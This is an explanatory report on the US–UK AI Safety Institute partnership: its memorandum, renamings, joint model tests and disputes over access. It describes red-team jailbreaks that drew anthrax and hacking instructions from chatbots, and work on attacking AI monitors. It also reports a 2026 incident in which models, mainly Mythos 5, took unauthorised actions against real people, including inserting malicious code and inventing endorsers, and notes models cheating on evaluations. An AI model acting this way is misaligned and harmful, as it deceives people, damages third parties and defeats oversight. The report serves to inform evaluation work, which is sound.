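# The US–UK AI Safety Institute partnership: its record and influence since 2024

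## What did the two governments promise in 2024, and what are the two institutes now?

The US–UK AI Safety Institute partnership is an arrangement between a British and an American government body to test advanced artificial intelligence together and share what they learn. It is based on a memorandum of understanding that the two governments signed on 1 April 2024, which states their intentions but is not legally binding. Both bodies were then called the AI Safety Institute, and both have since been renamed. The UK institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and then, apparently in the autumn of 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

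### Why governments wanted to test models themselves

Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, come from a handful of private companies. Before 2023, those companies decided which dangers to look for before a release and which outsiders, if any, to give access to. Governments review the work of drug makers and car makers, but they have mostly built nothing comparable for AI, and many lack the technical knowledge to police it, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

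The British effort began in 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at Downing Street. Sunak later told The New York Times that the three had said AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them, with profound consequences for government, jobs and national security. He concluded that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework." A state body also has a practical advantage in some of this testing, because judging whether a chatbot's recipe for a biological weapon would work takes knowledge that governments guard closely. The UK institute recruits from the intelligence agencies as well as from universities and technology companies.

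In November 2023, Sunak hosted world leaders at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and announced the UK institute there. The US government announced its own institute the same month, and the two governments said they intended to work together. The US institute originated in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. According to the government-technology news site MeriTalk, the order gave the institute the job of leading US efforts on AI safety and trust, including evaluating advanced models.

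### What a model evaluation involves

Evaluating a model means giving it tasks under controlled conditions and scoring the results. Some evaluations measure capability, or what the model can do at its best. For example, the UK institute tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In spring 2026, the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete the attack much faster.

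Other evaluations test a model's safeguards, the measures meant to stop a released model from helping with harmful requests. Testers act as attackers, a practice known as red teaming. The New York Times watched one such session in May 2026. Four specialists asked a chatbot in various ways for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, and the chatbot declined. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment with step-by-step instructions. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The testers pass such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

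A further measure is uplift, the extra ability that a person gains from having the model compared with working without it. Uplift is harder to measure, since it depends on people as well as software, and the methods are still unsettled: with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the US institute put a draft guide out for public comment only in November 2026. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency that houses the US institute. "SI" is the Trump administration's new term for AI.)

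Tests can show more conclusively that safeguards fail than that they work. If testers get the anthrax recipe, the safeguards have clearly failed, but if they don't, the result shows only that these testers couldn't get it with the time and tools they had. A model might also recognize a test and behave differently during it, which the UK institute studies as a separate research topic.

A pre-deployment test, done before the developer releases the model, leaves time to fix any problems found, but it requires access that the developer grants by voluntary agreement and could lawfully refuse. Once a model is on public sale, any customer can test it, at least through the interface the company offers. Testing an open-weight model requires no permission, because anyone can download its trained parameters and run it.

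### The memorandum and its promises

Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, signed the memorandum. Its terms are public through two British documents. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), a short note published on 2 April, summarises the memorandum's "key elements." The second document is Donelan's written statement of 16 April, UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), in which she presents the memorandum as a way to follow through on commitments from Bletchley Park. Neither government appears to have published the full text, so it may contain terms that are not public.

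The non-binding character shows in the verbs. Almost every line of the summary has the partners or the institutes "intend" to do something, which is how governments write when they want no legal obligations. The summary sets no deadlines and names no budget. Its general aim is an "interoperable programme of work," meaning that each institute should be able to use the other's methods and results. Under that heading come promises that reduce to six:

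1. Develop a shared approach to model evaluations, including methods, infrastructure and processes.
2. Carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model.
3. Collaborate on technical research into AI safety.
4. Explore exchanges of staff.
5. Share information across the full range of the institutes' activities, within the limits of national law and of contracts.
6. Work with other governments on similar partnerships and on international standards for safety testing.

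Several of these promises commit the governments to less than they seem to. The one test they promised was on a model already open to the public. The published terms do not mention pre-deployment tests, although Donelan told Parliament that the joint work would put the institutes "in a good position to evaluate the next generation" of models. The governments agreed only to explore staff exchanges, and a single meeting on the subject would satisfy that. Information sharing is subject to contracts, and the institutes see unreleased models under agreements with the companies. A developer could therefore give one institute access to its model on terms that prevent it from sharing the results with the other.

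The two British documents differ slightly on standards. In the summary, the partners "intend to work with other governments" on them, while in Donelan's statement to Parliament the institutes "will work together" to develop them. Neither wording is binding, so the difference is probably one of tone.

Some of the promises are easier for outsiders to check than others. The joint test is easy to check because the institutes have published joint tests. Research and standards work also produces documents, some of them through the International Network, the group of national AI institutes that formed in November 2024. Outsiders can only partly check the shared approach to evaluations. A published report can show whether the institutes ran the same tasks and scored them the same way, but probably not whether they use common software or exchange drafts.

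Information sharing and any talks about staff exchanges happen in private. The New York Times reports that the UK institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. A lack of public evidence that the institutes shared information is therefore only weak evidence that they did not.

### The institutes compared

The partners have always differed in size, and the funding gap between them is now wide. The funding and staff figures below come from The New York Times in May 2026.

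| | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Founding act | Sunak's announcement at Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Biden's executive order on AI, 2023 |
| Place in government | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, part of the Commerce Department |
| Money | £360 million (about $480 million) in government backing | About $10 million for 2026 |
| Staff | About 100 | Fewer than the UK institute |
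| Hold over developers | No regulatory power | Voluntary agreements |

The two sums are not directly comparable, because the American figure covers one year, while the British one has no stated period and looks like a total for several years. Even if the British money were spread over a decade, it would come to about $48 million a year, nearly five times the American amount. The UK institute can pay staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000, which is high for the British civil service. Even so, many of its recruits turned down far larger offers from AI companies.

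The two institutes are more alike in their legal basis. Both governments created them by executive decision rather than by statute, which makes them easy to redirect. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the US institute continued inside NIST under a new administration with other priorities. In Britain, the Labour government that replaced Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024 kept the institute. Both new governments later renamed their institutes, and neither needed a vote in its legislature.

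### New names and new mandates

Britain changed its institute first. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. He removed bias and freedom of speech from its focus, kept the work on chemical, biological and cyber risks, and added a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. In 2026 the institute mainly studies cyberthreats, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behavior, which fits the focus Kyle set fairly well. Its work on manipulation has included a study of how chatbots sway people's political opinions.

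The American change came four months later and went further. At the end of May 2025 the plan was still to keep "safety" in the name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described an early draft of a press release that left the institute with largely the same responsibilities, including international work. On 3 June Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used for too long "under the guise of national security." At an awards ceremony a week earlier, he had spoken of giving people somewhere to ask whether a model is safe, and added, "we're not going to regulate it," as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

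The new mandate, which MeriTalk reproduces, lists six tasks, none of which includes the word "safety". But the institute still writes guidelines, makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates models, now with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." It also stayed where it was, as NIST (2025) confirmed to its staff and advisers.

The 2025 mandate adds tasks that concern competition between states. The institute is to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and to look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in the adversaries' systems. It has since assessed Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It is also to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help secure "US dominance of international AI standards." The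 memorandum had included plans to work with other governments on such standards. The 2025 mandate lists the federal departments the institute should coordinate with, including Defense and Homeland Security, but does not mention the UK institute or any other foreign partner.

The latest renaming followed from an order Trump signed on 29 September 2026, which, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that letters, websites, reports and policy documents must use the new term, but existing rules, contracts and grants need not. The order defines the new term as whatever US law already calls AI, so it covers the same technology. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*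 that some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December.

NIST was among the agencies that responded quickly. Its long-standing topic page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), was last edited on 30 September, the day after the order. The exact date the US institute became CAISSI is less clear. NIST's July 2026 announcement of the joint evaluation with the UK institute still uses the name CAISI, while the 24 November notice on uplift uses CAISSI. The order is the most likely cause, which would put the change at the end of September or in the first weeks of October.

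This time the mandate hardly changed. The institute's current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the six tasks of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI." The only other notable change is administrative. The 2025 text had the institute work on standards with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, while the new text mentions only "NIST staff."

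## What did the joint tests find, and how good were they?

The two institutes have published three joint tests since their governments signed the memorandum, two in late 2024 and one in July 2026. In between, Anthropic and OpenAI described how both institutes had attacked the companies' safeguards and what the companies fixed as a result. The table lists all four pieces of work but leaves out exercises that included other countries, such as a three-country pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1.

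| Published | Subject | When the institutes tested | What they tested | Who published the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Before release | Biology, hacking, software and AI development, safeguards | Both institutes |
| 18 December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | Before release | Biology, hacking, software and AI development | Both institutes |
| 12 September 2025 | Safeguards and product security at Anthropic and OpenAI | Before and after release | Resistance to misuse and attack | The two companies |
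| 23 July 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | After release, before the weights were public | Hacking | Both institutes |

The UK institute's (UK AISI's) blog lists no other joint test with the Americans between February 2024 and late October 2026. Of the three joint tests, only the one on Kimi K3 was on a publicly accessible model, as the memorandum had promised. The 2024 tests went beyond that promise, because the institutes examined both models before their public release.

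### Two pre-deployment tests in 2024

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 are long out of date, so their scores now matter mainly as evidence of how the institutes worked. The US institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to NIST, it already planned to work closely with the UK institute in giving the companies feedback.

Each joint test in 2024 consisted of two evaluations published in one report. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the institutes' tests as "separate but complementary." Each institute ran its own tasks, and the two consulted on methods and on how to interpret the results. This covered more ground but gave them few chances to check each other's numbers. They used the same public set of questions only in the safeguards part of the Claude test, and each still chose its own attacks.

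In most tasks the model worked as an agent, meaning that a program passed its commands to a computer and returned the output until the model finished or ran out of turns. In the hacking challenges it had to find a piece of text hidden in a target system. The institutes gave it ten attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any succeeded. For comparison, they also tested three models already on sale, the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The o1 test added the upgraded Claude to the comparison.

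The main scores below come from the technical reports on Claude (US AISI and UK AISI) and o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Each cell gives the tested model's score followed by the best comparison model's, with standard errors where the institutes reported them.

| Tasks | Run by | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% against 35% | 45% ± 8 against 35% ± 8 |
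| Hacking, "technical non-expert" level | UK | 90% against 82% | 79% against 90% |
| Hacking, "apprentice" level | UK | 36% against 29% | 36% or 46% against 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 57% ± 7 against 46% ± 5 | 48% ± 4 against 49% ± 7 |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% against 64% | 50% against 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% against 35% | 57% against 58% |

The standard error estimates how far a score might have moved if the institutes had drawn a different set of tasks. It shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks, and with 40 challenges it is about eight points, so most of the differences in the table are too small to rank the models. At apprentice level (one to three years of professional experience), the UK institute tested Claude on only 14 challenges, so the upgraded model's 36% and its predecessor's 29% differ by one challenge.

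The clearest gain was o1's on the American hacking challenges. It solved 18 of the 40, while the best comparison models solved 14. It solved every challenge that any of the others did, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved. Compared with either runner-up, o1 solved four extra challenges and missed none that the other model solved. Two equally good models would produce a split that one-sided about one time in eight, so even this result is only suggestive.

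Only the US institute published biology results for Claude and o1. The UK institute also tested Claude's biological abilities but withheld its findings "at this time." The US institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Claude scored well below human experts on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, about level with them on data tables, and slightly above them on DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools. o1 appeared weaker than the experts on everything except tables. The questions test research skill rather than knowledge of weapons, and the US institute wrote that it remained uncertain how o1's abilities would translate into real-world risk.

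The safeguards results were much clearer. Both institutes routinely got past Claude's defences with jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model answer requests it should refuse. One attack that the UK institute had prepared against the previous version of the model worked unchanged on the new one. On a public set of harmful requests, the model complied with 78% on the first try and 98% within five tries. The institutes said other models of the time were similarly vulnerable.

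The o1 test did not cover safeguards, and OpenAI supplied a version that lacked some of the protections planned for release. That version also had faults in how it called software tools, so the institutes adapted their agents to work around them. On one group of tasks, o1 succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 73% for its predecessor, o1-preview. The faults probably explain more of this gap than the model's ability does, so the o1 scores may not reflect the performance of the released product.

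The reports contain some inconsistencies. In the Claude report, the best comparison model's score on the machine-learning tasks is 48% in the text and 46% in the detailed table. In the o1 report, o1's score on apprentice-level challenges is 46% in the overview and 36% in a later section, and the institutes repeated the lower figure in their public summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The higher figure is probably right, because the later section counts 13 challenges at that level, and six solved out of 13 is 46%, while no whole number solved gives 36%. If so, o1 probably tied with the best comparison model.

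A more serious problem is that the upgraded Claude, which appears in both reports, scored differently in each. Within a month, its apprentice-level score rose from 36% to 46% and its machine-learning score fell from 57% to 49%. The institutes had changed the number of apprentice-level challenges, and the attempts and turn limits for the machine-learning tests. Such changes could evidently move a score by as much as most of the gaps between models.

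The institutes called the findings preliminary and warned readers not to take them as a sign that either model was safe to release. They also spent far less on each task than a human expert would cost, so a patient user could probably get more out of the models than the institutes did.

### Nineteen months without a joint test

After the o1 report, the institutes published no joint evaluation of a model for about 19 months. They kept testing, and some of their work overlapped.

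The best evidence is from September 2025. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how both institutes tested several versions of the system the company uses to detect and block jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found a range of weaknesses, some before deployment and some after. Anthropic patched some of them, and one finding led it to restructure the safeguards rather than fix only that fault.

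The institutes divided the work at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the US institute found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with another weakness, these could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. From May 2025, the UK institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, its policy enforcement and the training of its monitoring systems. The UK institute judged that the safeguards as a whole had become substantially stronger.

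It is harder to tell how closely the two institutes worked together. CAISI (2025) described its share as "completed in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute," and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also credited the partnership. Anthropic's account supports this, since both institutes attacked the same defences. OpenAI's account reads more like two separate projects, one with each institute, announced together.

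Separately, the institutes published work about different countries' models. The UK institute wrote mostly about American ones. Its Frontier AI Trends Report, released in December 2025, was based on two years of tests. Success on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities*. In April 2026, the institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the institute's simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish one of the institute's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

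The US institute's best-known reports from the same months are about Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and the best American model led on almost all of them. When attacked with a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI later judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, to be the most capable Chinese model at the time, though still behind the leading American models.

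In a statement released with the DeepSeek report, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted." The measurements may well be sound, but a British institute would have had good reason not to put its name to that announcement.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. The institutes published their findings on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The assessment presents a single set of findings under both names, unlike the 2024 reports, which separated British and American results.

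One part used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 tasks. Each task gives the model a real flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and scores how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open-weight model at hacking, scored 24%. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that the leading American models averaged 76%. The difference was largest at the final stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. Kimi K3 did not reach that stage on any task, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20.

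The other part was the simulated corporate network from the UK institute's own tests. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying the attack, which it completed in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network.

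Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45% (the exact 95% interval). The best American model succeeded seven times in ten, for an interval of about 35% to 93%. Although these ranges overlap, two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time. The ranking is therefore fairly reliable, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The ExploitBench result, none of 41 against about 20, is firmer.

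The institutes listed several reasons for caution themselves:

- The evaluation was preliminary and used few benchmarks, partly because of how Kimi K3 was hosted.
- The estimate of the model's overall hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone, while other models' estimates drew on more tasks.
- The simulated network has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberate path for the attacker.
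- The American models ran with their system-level safeguards switched off, although the public versions have them on.

The last point makes sense for measuring capability, but it means the comparison does not show how much help an ordinary criminal could get from each model. Kimi K3 might pose more risk to the public in this way than its scores suggest.

The UK institute partly agrees with a common objection that this kind of test understates open-weight models. Days earlier, it had published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which used the same simulated network. It wrote there that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" what such models can do, because it had not tuned the set-up to them. Each attempt at the network was also capped at 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). A model that works through a problem at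 length can hit such a cap before it runs out of ability, and the UK institute had found in other work that summer that raising caps on computing changes measured capability. I expect better tuning to narrow the gap somewhat.

The same network gives a rough estimate of the gap in time. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps on it. If the conditions were the same, Kimi K3's 17 steps put it about five months behind the American frontier. That is within the four to seven months that the UK institute had just estimated for other open-weight models, and it leaves defenders little time to prepare.

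Politicians and journalists drew selectively on these results. Lutnick posted that "CAISI's latest report" showed America still in the lead, crediting only the US institute. Shen's headline described Kimi K3 as "well behind" its rivals, while TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* led with the one success in ten.

### How good the tests were

A government test is worth more if the testers are independent of the developer, have enough time, publish the details and let others repeat the work, and if the findings change what the developer does.

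The institutes ran the three joint tests themselves and have no commercial stake in the results. The 2025 work is less independent, because the companies wrote the main accounts and chose which findings to disclose. The Kimi K3 result could be slanted by the US government's interest in how American models compare with Chinese ones, though the British co-signature is some protection against that.

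The institutes had little time for any of the three joint tests. They had "a limited period" with Claude and o1, and did not publish the number of days. The UK institute wrote that time constraints kept it from estimating the upper limit of o1's abilities. The report on Kimi K3 came out only a week after the model's release. By contrast, the UK institute's work on OpenAI's safeguards lasted from May to August 2025, with meetings about once a week. OpenAI concluded that such ongoing work can yield more than one-off tests before a release.

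Outsiders can rerun the public benchmarks from 2024, but not on the pre-release models that the institutes tested. Most of the UK institute's hacking challenges (32 of 47) are private, which helps keep the answers out of models' training data but prevents outside checks. The Kimi K3 results should be the easiest to check, because both the model's weights and ExploitBench are public. Outsiders cannot reproduce the results for the leading American models in that comparison, because the institutes did not name them and ran them without their usual safeguards.

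The institutes have published less detail over time. The Claude report runs to more than 40 pages and includes scores on individual tasks, while the Kimi K3 findings fit on one web page. Two days before that page appeared, UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. The institutes did not state on the Kimi K3 page whether they had checked for cheating.

There is no public sign that a joint test delayed or stopped a release. The institutes gave Anthropic and OpenAI their findings before the 2024 launches and published them 28 days after Anthropic's launch and 13 days after OpenAI's. Anthropic released Claude even though both institutes had beaten its safeguards. OpenAI's safety document for o1 mentioned the institutes' tests but left out the results. Moonshot went ahead and published Kimi K3's weights, according to TechInformed. Only the 2025 safeguard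 testing clearly changed products, and the institutes published no technical report on it.

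## How far did voluntary access let the institutes see the companies' models?

The memorandum gave neither institute any power over a developer, since no company signed it and it does not bind even the two governments. AISI announced it in April 2024 as an agreement to test models jointly and "share model access," but the companies controlled that access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, that it relies on goodwill, and that changing this would take legislation. The US institute also depends on voluntary agreements.

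### What a company grants

Voluntary access consists of separate permissions, and a company can grant some and refuse others. The first determines which version of the model the institutes can test. Developers keep changing a model until its release, so the institutes test a snapshot that may differ from the final product. The o1 test in 2024 is a well-documented case of incomplete access. OpenAI supplied an unfinished version, so the institutes could not measure what customers would receive.

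The developer's launch date usually limits how long the institutes can test a model. The Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, raised the lack of time in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, its response to the institutes' first joint test.

To measure a model's full ability, testers also need permission to switch off its safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the UK institute, as a "trusted testing partner", may disable the filters that developers use to block hacking requests. OpenAI (2026) likewise describes giving outside testers custom configurations with lowered safeguards. This access is probably the most valuable part of the arrangement, since testing the public product cannot replace it.

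The institutes seem to get much less access to the internals of closed models. In the joint tests, they gave models tasks and studied the output, and they did not report examining any closed model's trained parameters. Some companies have given access to other things that customers never see. In July 2026, AISI published early lessons from attacking the monitors that frontier companies use on their own AI systems.

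The last permission concerns publication. Raconteur's *Inside the UK’s AI Security Institute* reported that the institute had evaluated 22 anonymised models but published only two detailed evaluations. All 22 models were vulnerable to jailbreaks, but outsiders did not learn which company's safeguards were weakest. The full agreements do not appear to be public, so it is hard to tell whether a company insisted on anonymity or the institute offered it.

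### Who agreed to what

The US institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. NIST announced that the agreements would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026.

The UK institute started earlier. It had begun pre-deployment tests by February 2024, two months before the memorandum, according to a progress report on AISI's list of posts. The memorandum therefore cannot be the source of British access to unreleased models.

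| Developer | Agreement with the US institute | Arrangement the UK institute has announced |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2024 | "Ongoing voluntary collaborations," described in September 2025 |
| OpenAI | August 2024 | The same |
| Google DeepMind | May 2026 | A research memorandum expanding earlier work, December 2025 |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Capability and safeguard testing, May 2026 |
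| xAI | May 2026 | None on its blog by late October 2026 |

The dates in the table are announcement dates. Access may have begun earlier or been narrower than an announcement suggests. For example, a research memorandum need not include any right to see an unreleased model.

### How the US government came to control access

Until the summer of 2026, testing depended mainly on whether a company would agree to it. Then the US government began to decide who could use the most capable American models. In mid-June it blocked Anthropic's latest software over safety fears, and about two weeks later it let the company supply some "trusted" American firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The temporary export restrictions covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and in effect banned foreign users, according to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly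 withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). The Commerce Department said it was worried that users could get around the models' guardrails.

The UK institute was testing Mythos 5 by 25 July, so the restrictions did not keep the model from it for long, if at all. But in mid-July, CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, a choice the developers had previously made themselves. Constantin (2026) notes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the report relied on two unnamed people and that the White House called participation "voluntary."

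Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, on 1 September. The model has relaxed safeguards and is offered only to approved partners. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had given American testers access but had not submitted the model to the UK institute. This was the first time the company had left the institute out, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

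Because Anthropic did not sell Mythos 5.1 to the public, the institute could not buy access after the launch, as it could with an ordinary chatbot. Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving the institute out. It said in its launch announcement that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic. But according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times of concern in Whitehall and the institute. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, describes British fears that only Washington would get to review frontier models.

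A likely explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK institute until the US government had tested them. An unnamed senior administration official said that the companies are American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model." The aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

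Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that those involved said little on the record. Anthropic would not discuss the request with Politico, nor OpenAI with Bloomberg, and neither outlet got a reply from the White House. Henry de Zoete, the UK institute's director, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model, so there is a named source for the withholding of Mythos 5.1. The account of the White House request depends on unnamed sources, but these include officials from both governments, and neither government is known to have denied it.

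The claim that this policy covered "every" new model is doubtful, because the UK institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the week of its release, at the beginning of September. The Americans may have already finished with Astra, or they may have applied the policy unevenly. It is also unclear how many models the request kept from the institute. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treats Opus 5.5 as Anthropic's second refusal in a month, but neither company confirmed this to him, and his account relies on Politico's report of the request.

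The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters account of the story, said developers could again give the British government early access "without running afoul" of the administration. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) repeats the Telegraph's explanation that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied behind the scenes, and adds that the reversal also covered Google DeepMind's models. The administration does not seem to have given a public reason for the reversal.

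Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned "after 17 days," which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories and probably understates the interruption. If Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 because of the American request, as Butcher assumes, the request must date from about the beginning of September, and the interruption would have lasted closer to six weeks.

### What the UK institute has seen since

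The best evidence that access returned comes from the institute's own tests. On 2 December it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on "pre-deployment testing." The models tested included a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Anthropic had therefore given the institute generous access to an unreleased model from the family it had withheld in September.

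The report also covers a newer model, code-named DERWENT, whose developer the institute did not disclose. It seems that either the developer shared the model on condition of anonymity or the institute chose not to name it.

The tests don't show whether the British institute now gets models at the same time as the Americans or only after the Americans have finished testing. The report on Mythos 5.2 is consistent with either. Neither Anthropic nor the institute has announced that the British testers ever received Mythos 5.1.

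Technical cooperation had continued throughout. On 28 September, while the American request was apparently still in force, the institute published a test of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. On 23 October, Anthropic and the institute published companion studies of what went wrong in a British test that summer.

### The testing incident in July

That test would be an obvious reason to keep a powerful hacking model away from the institute. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, the models took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

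In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer caught the attempt. AISI noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, stopped the tests within about an hour and published its report on 4 August. It found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that it had been too slow to revisit its judgment about internet access as models improved.

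The institute then paused its riskiest hacking tests. It was able to resume most testing only around the end of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 during the pause, so even with access, the institute might not have been able to run all its hacking tests on the model immediately.

There is no public evidence that the incident played a part in the dispute, though the timing is suggestive. The American official quoted by Politico gave another reason, and the British accounts do not mention the incident. OpenAI also let the institute test Astra a month after the incident, even though the company rates that model's hacking ability as "critical." In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic explained that open internet access had been standard in the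 institute's hacking tests at the time, and it examined its own model's behaviour at length. The incident may still have strengthened the position of officials who already wanted the Americans to go first.

### Should testing be compulsory?

One argument for voluntary access is that developers have supplied unreleased models, removed safeguards on request and, in 2025, repaired serious flaws within days. A law could require a company to hand over a model, but it would be harder to make engineers explain how the model works or meet with testers every week. A company that expected its regulator to punish it for a bad result would also have a reason to share as little as the law allowed.

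The UK institute has taken this side. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the day after the Telegraph's report, it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wanted to develop good practice with industry. It has some interest in taking this position while it depends on the companies' goodwill. The position also fits its original job. The British government founded it to study models and provide "technical tools for governance and regulation," as *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* put it, and left regulation itself to others.

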